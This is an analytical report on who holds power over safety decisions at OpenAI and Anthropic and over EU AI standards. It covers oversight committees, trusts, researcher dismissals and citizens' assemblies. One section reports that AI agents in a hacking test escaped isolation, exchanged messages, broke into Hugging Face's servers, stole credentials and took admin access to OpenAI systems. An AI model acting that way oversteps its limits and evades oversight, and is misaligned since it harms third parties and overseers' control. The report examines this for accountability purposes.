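| G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi | A risk committee within management | 90% |

The 90% and 75% scores can't show whether committees or single officers work better, because SaferAI treated the two as separate good practices. A company with both an officer and an advisory committee could score well on both.

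The scores also measure what companies document rather than what they do, so a company would score well if it published excellent procedures and then ignored them. OpenAI can earn 90% for having an advisory committee even though its leaders are free to ignore the committee's advice. Companies that follow excellent procedures without publishing them would score badly. The low median is still informative, because a company that has not written down who is responsible for a decision will find it difficult to hold anyone to account afterwards.

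The scores are also somewhat out of date. The assessment covered version 2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic then rewrote in February 2026, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which OpenAI is now replacing.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The SAG can only be as good as the evidence it receives, so it matters who prepares that evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to the report, the company had given this work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological risks and hacking.

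OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the research leaders for its three risk areas all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the newspaper's account, then added the denial and admitted that comment should have been sought before publication. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe senior staff responsible for separate subjects, and they differ mainly on whether those staff still form a team. For accountability, it matters more whether anyone is responsible for assessing the overall risk. A model's abilities to hack and to evade its developers' controls might each be only moderately worrying when considered separately, but much more dangerous together. Specialists who each look at one subject could miss this.

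If Jain is responsible for combining their findings, OpenAI has one person who can answer for the evidence that reaches the SAG. That could be better than a team with an unclear leader. But the company had not previously named her as the executive in charge of this work, so outsiders would have learned who was responsible only because of a disputed news story.

### Three dismissals and a letter to three bodies

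In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

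OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on confidential information. In its first statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said that an investigation had confirmed this and that their conduct had broken the trust its work depends on. After the researchers responded publicly, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company gave few details. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with it. Balesni said he believed the company had put its short-term interests ahead of safety.

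Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang's case was different. She had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but she accidentally opened a sensitive message before the company removed her access. By her account, she reported the mistake within minutes.

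A letter to OpenAI was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that all three are responsible for overseeing safety. The letter's requests are that OpenAI keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, avoid developing models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

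None of the three bodies clearly had the power to grant all of this. The SAG can recommend safeguards for a model, but the framework gives it no role in staff discipline, and its members are appointed by the leaders whose decision the letter disputes. The SSC can demand information from those leaders, but the leaders themselves would normally set rules for employees. Writing to all three bodies may simply have been a way to reach as many influential people as possible, but an employee who could not tell which of them would act might sensibly do the same.

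The letter describes a similar problem before the dismissals. Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, understood that they supported it, and checked in with his own managers. OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR investigation while Korbak was carrying it out. If these accounts are accurate, Balesni and Korbak had encouragement from several people, but no permission that any of those people would later defend.

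A single officer who could give staff written permission to contact outside evaluators might have prevented part of the dispute. Staff would have known what they could share, and OpenAI could have shown exactly which limit someone had crossed. The company has a legitimate interest in such limits, since a careless disclosure about a model that can hack could be dangerous. But the officer could also have refused all contact, so staff would need a way to appeal to the board. Clearer rules about outsiders would not have helped Wang, whose case was about an email account.

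Korbak and colleagues were most worried that the people who remain might now be afraid to disagree openly or to speak to outside experts. This would damage oversight by either an RSO or a SAG, because both depend on researchers who are willing to report that a test went badly, and neither would necessarily notice if those researchers became more cautious.

Anthropic's rules would not clearly have protected the three either. The company promises to shield employees from retaliation if they report that it may have broken its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Those promises may not cover a researcher whom the company accuses of breaking a rule by telling an outside evaluator too much.

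## Boards and trusts with power to stop an AI company

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later he was back in his job, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors.

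OpenAI's directors had the legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and investors had no vote on who sat on its board. But the board still had to back down and reinstate him, which suggests that legal power alone may not be enough for a board to stop an AI company.

### Authority on paper and decisions that last

Formal authority is the right to make a decision under a company's rules, but whether the decision lasts depends partly on employees and investors, whom those rules barely mention. Employees can resign, and investors can withhold money for computing power. AI companies are especially exposed to resignations because rivals are eager to hire their researchers, and a company that lost most of them would have little left for its board to oversee.

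Directors who foresee a revolt will rarely use their largest powers. Suppose dismissing the chief executive is worth 10 to the directors if the decision lasts, but they lose 20 if it fails, because they then lose their seats and all influence over later decisions. They should dismiss the executive only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. Delaying a release by a few weeks might be worth only 3, but they might lose just 1 if the attempt fails, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above a quarter. A board may therefore restrain a company more often by delaying releases than by threatening to dismiss its chief executive.

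The events of 2023 are weaker evidence about safety decisions, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal. Employees might accept a halt more readily if the board showed them that a model was dangerous, or they might resist it more strongly because it could reduce the value of their shares.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

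OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024. Altman sat on it at first but stepped down the same year, which observers saw as giving it more independence, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. In September 2024 OpenAI adopted the committee's recommendations and made it an independent committee of the board (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Executives would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

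Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

At that point OpenAI could have changed the committee's powers whenever it liked. This became harder in October 2025, when the company turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for a set of commitments. These are the main ones that bear on stopping a model:

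- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the commercial company's directors and can remove them.
- The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safeguards up to and including a halt to a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
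- The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the commercial board's meetings. Within a year, at least one more director had to sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The commercial company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, their main effect was to make OpenAI accountable to people outside the company. It now has to explain itself to two elected officials if it weakens the committee.

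In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman. He said the committee had twice "formally requested" a delay of models and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He added that the company had not pushed back.

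Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. How strong a check it provides is harder to tell, because he did not specify which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. Nobody outside the company yet knows whether a halt would last if it cost the company a large part of its revenue.

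### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities before release. About 700 AI agents took part, carrying out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private collections of code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

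Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, gives the fullest account of the company's decisions in the context of its promises to the attorneys general. The account relies heavily on what OpenAI later disclosed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another start exchanging messages. A team notices such messages that month but does not grasp their significance. |
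| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a test of the models but advise that stopping it "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has also reported to law enforcement. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards, slower training and plans to update its safety framework. |
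| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the incident. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run. |

Not For Private Gain concludes that these details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That conclusion calls for some caution, because warnings look clearer in hindsight, and the message exchanges in May may have looked like a curiosity at the time. But by 7 July the staff had seen suspicious activity, a crashed server and agents working around their isolation, and somebody still decided to restart the tests. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

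OpenAI then took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. An overseer can hardly stop something the company has not noticed.

### What the committee did, and what nobody outside knows

OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident. The committee's role in the events before 21 July is unknown. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures or whether it had any say in the decision to resume testing.

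If the committee knew about the crash and accepted the restart, its members share the blame for what followed. If nobody told them, most of the blame belongs to the people who withheld the information or failed to see its importance. The members might still be at fault under Thompson's test of ignorance, because a committee that oversees safety should probably have required staff to report such events. Overseeing the investigation would then be awkward for the committee, since one of the questions is whether its own reporting rules were good enough.

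The incident also shows a limit of the committee's best-known power. Halting a release does not protect the public from harm that models cause before release, as these models did. The October 2025 agreements include the safety of model development in the committee's remit and give it a right to approve some of the company's safety and security actions. But OpenAI has not published the wording of that right or explained which actions it covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether resuming a dangerous test needed the committee's approval.

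Even a clear right of approval might not have been enough. Only three days passed between the server crash and the restart, over a holiday weekend, and all SSC members serve part-time. In that time, somebody would have had to recognise the problem and explain it to them well enough for them to act.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the commercial company. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may not have been describing the SSC's role. Still, his remark fits poorly with an agreement that makes the nonprofit responsible for checking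 the company's safety decisions.

The committee may have help despite the lack of public evidence. OpenAI must provide resources under a support agreement that it has not published, and the committee regularly deals with the company's safety teams. But those teams work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later he signed the critical report.

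### A new member and outside investigators

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems follow human intentions, and later founded a nonprofit research centre that works on the same problem. He can observe the commercial board's meetings but has no vote there. The appointment therefore seems to meet the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about seven weeks before the deadline.

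The Foundation presented the appointment as building on the 2025 agreements, not as a response to the incident. Whatever the reason, it addresses part of the criticism by giving the committee a second member with the expertise to question test results. Christiano is also unlikely to be complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

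Christiano may be unusually well informed, but he is a part-time member, and one expert does not replace a staff. He also remains an adviser to the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will now take no part in model evaluations or in anything concerning OpenAI.

OpenAI also turned to two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for evidence. They investigated how the agents had behaved and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The three dismissed researchers requested continuing access for outside evaluators. Such access could give the SSC much of what it lacks, provided the evaluators can report to the committee directly. If their findings reach it only through executives, it will depend on the same people as before.

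### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees, and what they control

Anthropic's outside overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), chooses most of the company's directors. The board oversees the people who decide whether to release a model, and the trust does not ordinarily make that decision itself.

The trust has places for five trustees, and its arrangements are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves, although the company's founders helped to select the first ones. In October 2026 four places were filled:

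- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems to fit the trustees' careers, whereas Kolter and Christiano, on the SSC, are both AI researchers. The difference matters more if the trustees have to judge a model's risks themselves than if their main task is to pick good directors.

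The trust holds a special share with no claim on profits. At first this share let it elect only a minority of the board, but it now elects and can remove four of the seven directors. Its powers over other decisions vary widely.

| Decision | The trust's power |
|---|---|
| Choosing four of the seven directors | Elects and removes them, though others can contest its choice for one seat |
| An ordinary model release | No direct power |
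| A Risk Report that relies heavily on dangers rivals already create | Must approve it, along with the board |
| Certain major actions, such as transferring a very capable model | Receives advance notice |
| Daily management and strategy | No authority |

The last row comes from Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a newsletter's reading of the filing for Anthropic's share offering. The right to advance notice comes from loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post examining the company's charter before the offering. Notice is useful because the trust could ask its directors to stop the action, or replace them if they refused.

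The table may be incomplete. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported in late October that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. At the start of that month, according to loops, neither the trust's founding agreement nor a separate agreement on how it votes was public. An undisclosed power to block could still work well inside the company, but outsiders could not blame the trustees for failing to use a power they cannot confirm exists.

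### When four directors out of seven are not enough

Even if the trust elects a majority of the board, its directors can outvote the others only if they agree. Suppose a release ought to be stopped, but the three other directors will support it anyway. If each of the trust's four directors independently votes to stop it 80% of the time, all four will do so, as they must to stop the release, only 41% of the time. Five such people on a separate safety committee, deciding by majority, would stop it 94% of the time. If the trust's directors shared their evidence and tended to reach the same view, they would stop it more than 41% of the time, but never more than 80%, because each votes to stop it only that often.

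A vacancy makes the problem worse. A director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, which left the board with six directors, three of them elected by the trust. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Those three could therefore have voted together to stop something and lost to the executive they were overseeing.

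The trust could have removed this weakness by filling the seat, and there is no evidence that anyone created the vacancy deliberately. But the seat stayed empty for at least five months, during which the company released several major models and prepared to sell shares to the public.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, Anthropic's closest counterpart to the SSC. In October its two members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Both hold board seats that the trust fills. Like the SSC's members, they have other work, and neither is an AI researcher.

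### The founders' 50.1% after the share offering

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026 and announced on 20 November that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Public investors gained very little control over the company in return, although an investment of that size normally brings some.

Anthropic describes its voting rules in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share has no claim on profits, and selling more stock to the public does not reduce its voting power.

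The founders decide by majority how to cast these votes, so any four of the seven can control the result. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if no majority agrees, the founders' votes follow the split among public shareholders. In that case, public shareholders decide the matter. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

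The founders' 50.1% of the vote and the trust's power over the board apply to different decisions. The founders normally win when shareholders vote on a general proposal, but their special share has no vote when the trust elects its directors. Together, the trust and the founders choose the whole board, so an investor who bought a billion shares could not elect anyone against their wishes.

This protects safety decisions from one of the pressures OpenAI's board faced in 2023. Shareholders cannot remove directors for delaying a profitable model, and as a public benefit corporation Anthropic has some legal protection if they sue. But they can still sell their shares. A falling price would make it harder to raise money and would hurt employees who own stock, so investors may influence the company without winning a vote.

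### An employee vote on the seat that decides the majority

For one of the trust's four board seats, if the trust names a new director or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The prospectus also describes a special class of employee shares that can vote on a few matters and that the founders can't hold.

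That one seat out of seven gives the trust its majority. Without it, the trust would control three seats, the same number as the founders. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

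Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff may be able to settle at least one kind of dispute by voting, which is more orderly and might let the trust win a disagreement that would otherwise end in mass resignations. But a vote gives the final decision to people whose savings may depend heavily on the company, even though the structure is meant to keep trustees free of financial interests.

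The balance of power should shift towards the trust as the founders leave. After their special share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which will make a sudden takeover harder. The trust's share has no expiry date.

### Comparing the two structures

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check on a release | The SSC can halt it | The LTBT usually acts through directors |
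| What directors must consider in a safety decision | Only the mission | Profits, the people affected and the public benefit purpose |
| Who selects the overseers | The Foundation's board selects the SSC's members | Trustees select new trustees |
| Public officials with a special agreement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None known |

OpenAI gives its outside overseers a clearer right to say no than Anthropic does. The SSC can order a halt without persuading the chief executive or arguing that the halt is good for shareholders. At Anthropic, two company insiders, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, hold the strongest power to refuse. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus that the board must settle such questions.

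Anthropic may do better at informing its overseers. Its Risk Reports regularly give the trustees evidence, although the company can rewrite the policy that requires them. OpenAI's SSC has much more power over a release but, as far as outsiders know, no staff of its own to help it decide when to use that power. Either company could copy the other's better feature without changing how many people decide.

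The SSC would be easier to blame for a disastrous release than Anthropic's trustees, because its members had the power to stop the model. An inquiry could ask whether they knew of the danger and why they did nothing. Anthropic's trustees could fairly answer that they only choose directors, and the directors could answer that the executives had approved the release. The trustees would not have that excuse in a case that needed the trust's approval. They would also deserve some blame if they had left an incompetent director in place or a board seat empty.

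Removing the overseers is difficult in both companies. The Foundation has no shareholders, and most of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". If the directors decided the SSC was too strict, they could probably replace its members without formally weakening its powers. The attorneys general might object if they noticed. OpenAI is reportedly planning its own share offering for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's rights will survive.

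The trustees serve one-year terms, but this may do little to keep them accountable because they decide among themselves whether to replace a trustee. loops presumes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, under conditions the company had not published. That would remove all five trustees at once, including any who had done the job well.

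## Standards committees and citizens' assemblies

Anthropic's trustees may be hard to remove, but their names are public. The European Union has entrusted part of its AI rules to a committee that does not publish its members' names.

The EU's AI Act sets out duties for high-risk AI systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, in general terms. For example, a provider must reduce a system's risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not specify that level. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The committee responsible for writing them is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. CEN-CENELEC consists of the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, according to Euronews (2025).

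### How a legal duty becomes a standard

One duty under the Act is to run a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to check and correct its own work. A standard for this duty goes through five steps.

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard. It made its first request on AI in May 2023.

2. Experts write a draft in a working group. To take part, a company or charity usually joins a national standards body, pays its fee and asks for a place in the national delegation.

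3. The draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and send in comments. Anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation coordinates.

4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, in which larger countries carry more weight. A "mirror committee" in each country settles its position beforehand.

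5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard gains legal effect only at the fifth step. A company that follows it then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat the company as having met the corresponding duty. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then show that their method is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

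Following a standard does not guarantee a good result. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that standards tend to prescribe processes more than outcomes, which can make outcomes harder to enforce. A recruitment company could run every required bias check and still sell a biased program.

Experts in the working groups try to reach consensus, which standards bodies define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points. Consensus becomes harder as a group grows. If each expert independently has a 3% chance of holding out against a particular clause, a group of 10 will meet no such opposition 74% of the time, but a group of 60 only 16% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because the person running the group can decide that a lone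 objector is not important enough to stop the draft. This discretion also gives that person considerable power.

A dispute delayed the start of work on the quality management standard by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Some participants wanted to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Others objected that it treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission agreed with the objectors.

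### Who takes part

The campaign group searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21 or whom others described as involved.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The list was incomplete, since the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts at the time. People who advertise their committee work online also may not be typical.

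In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials accepted that industry was still the majority, but called this a functional feature of highly technical work. A year later, however, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025, and the results are on a platform that the public cannot access.

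Both claims could be true. If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's list counted as independents, the companies' share would fall to 38% and everyone else would have a majority. Which side has the majority may therefore depend on who pays the consultants, which they do not have to declare publicly.

CEN and CENELEC answer the criticism by pointing to the committee's openness. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes participation in the committee as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. An organisation for small businesses runs the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The EU also pays four organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment to take part in standards work of all kinds. The consumers' organisation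 gets about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000.

Those four organisations have no vote, but a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert told the campaign group about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position rather than simply vote as their employer wished, but they could influence that position while the committee was forming it.

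Having time to work on a standard may matter more than having a vote on it. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts were involved by May 2025, along with over 1,000 in the mirror committees. If the officer's experience is typical, most of them have little influence over the text, while companies that can pay someone to work on it full-time have a great deal. This resembles capture by a shared outlook more than bribery, since everyone involved may sincerely think the companies' existing practices are sensible.

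### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses its first deadline |
| August 2025 | It misses an extended deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
| 14 October 2026 | The first standard, on quality management, takes legal effect |
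| April 2027 | Several other standards are due |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for systems in listed areas such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for AI in regulated products such as machinery (originally August 2027) |

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the campaign group's sources suspected that large technology companies were stalling because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The sources offered no proof, and Smith's reasons could explain the delay without any stalling.

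The emergency measures reduced participation somewhat to speed up the work. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before they went to the working groups for final comments. If a draft passed the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. They also postponed unrelated new projects, according to another issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Smith describes heated debates among the experts about working methods, participation rules and governance.

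Lawmakers then changed the Act's timetable through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The late standards are one of its stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

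It may not have helped much. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard on 30 July 2026. The standard took legal effect 76 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If CEN and CENELEC publish another standard at the end of April 2027 and the Commission takes as long to give it legal effect, companies will have about four and a half months to adapt before the rules start in December. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards are late again.

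None of this yet applies to general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them and had instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity.

### Who answers for a weak or late standard

The experts who write a weak standard are hard to blame because outsiders do not know who they are. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. National bodies can say they voted for a compromise. This is an extreme form of the problem of many hands, with hundreds of contributors and no public record of who contributed what.

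The European Commission is easier to hold responsible, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission approves it. In January 2025 the Commission denied responsibility both for what the standards contain and for how CEN and CENELEC write them. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with a 2016 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of standards work. In February 2026 the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and assess the final drafts, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content.

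The Commission would also struggle to claim that it didn't know about problems in a standard. Seven of its officials have registered as observers of the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. If the Commission approves a standard with such a problem, it will have had both the information and the power to prevent it. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a published standard, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw it, and so judges its own earlier approval.

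It is less clear who is responsible for delays. The Commission cannot order private experts to agree, and CEN and CENELEC can blame the scale of the request. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" in place of missing standards. In February 2026 it was not planning to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, since it would have to find the expertise to write detailed technical rules that companies could follow. But this power puts little pressure on the committee if nobody expects the Commission to use it.

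The postponement may also have weakened companies' incentive to finish the standards quickly. Under the original timetable, a company without a standard in August 2026 would still have had to meet the legal duties, and to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity. Once lawmakers had moved the dates partly because standards were missing, companies that dislike the duties had some reason to hope that further delay to the standards would bring another postponement.

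Publishing who takes part would not speed up the work, but it would help outsiders work out whom to blame for the result. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest, which would shut out the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a fair reason to let the companies take part, but a poor reason not to name participants' employers. The Commission also argued that draft standards and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

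The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished standards of this kind. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

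### How a citizens' assembly works

The acceptable level of bias in a recruitment program is partly a question of values, on which engineers have no more authority than job applicants. Advocates of citizens' assemblies think ordinary people should help answer such questions, provided they have time to learn about them first.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and interested parties, question them, and discuss the subject in small groups with trained facilitators. They then draft recommendations and vote on them, and the sponsor, usually a government, decides how to respond.

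Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI while it chaired the EU's Council of ministers in 2024. Sixty people met over three weekends between February and April. But the EU's negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, so the members' views came too late to influence its main provisions, though they could still inform later policy. A sponsor can thus limit an assembly's influence through its timing, without interfering in its discussions.

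In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with several AI companies, including Meta, on a forum about AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making purchases for a user. About 500 people in the United States and India took part online. The forum was a deliberative poll, a method related to the citizens' assembly. In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again.

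Participants tended to support agents for low-risk tasks and were more cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. The results did not bind the companies, and because they were survey answers rather than agreed demands, an outsider would find it hard to show that a company had ignored them.

### Writing a model's principles with the public

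In the best-known attempt to let the public shape an AI model, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public involvement in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to help write a list of principles for a model to follow. Anthropic already trains its Claude models partly with a list of this kind, which it calls a constitution. The model compares possible answers and learns to prefer those that fit the principles better. The public's list was an alternative to Anthropic's own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes the experiment.

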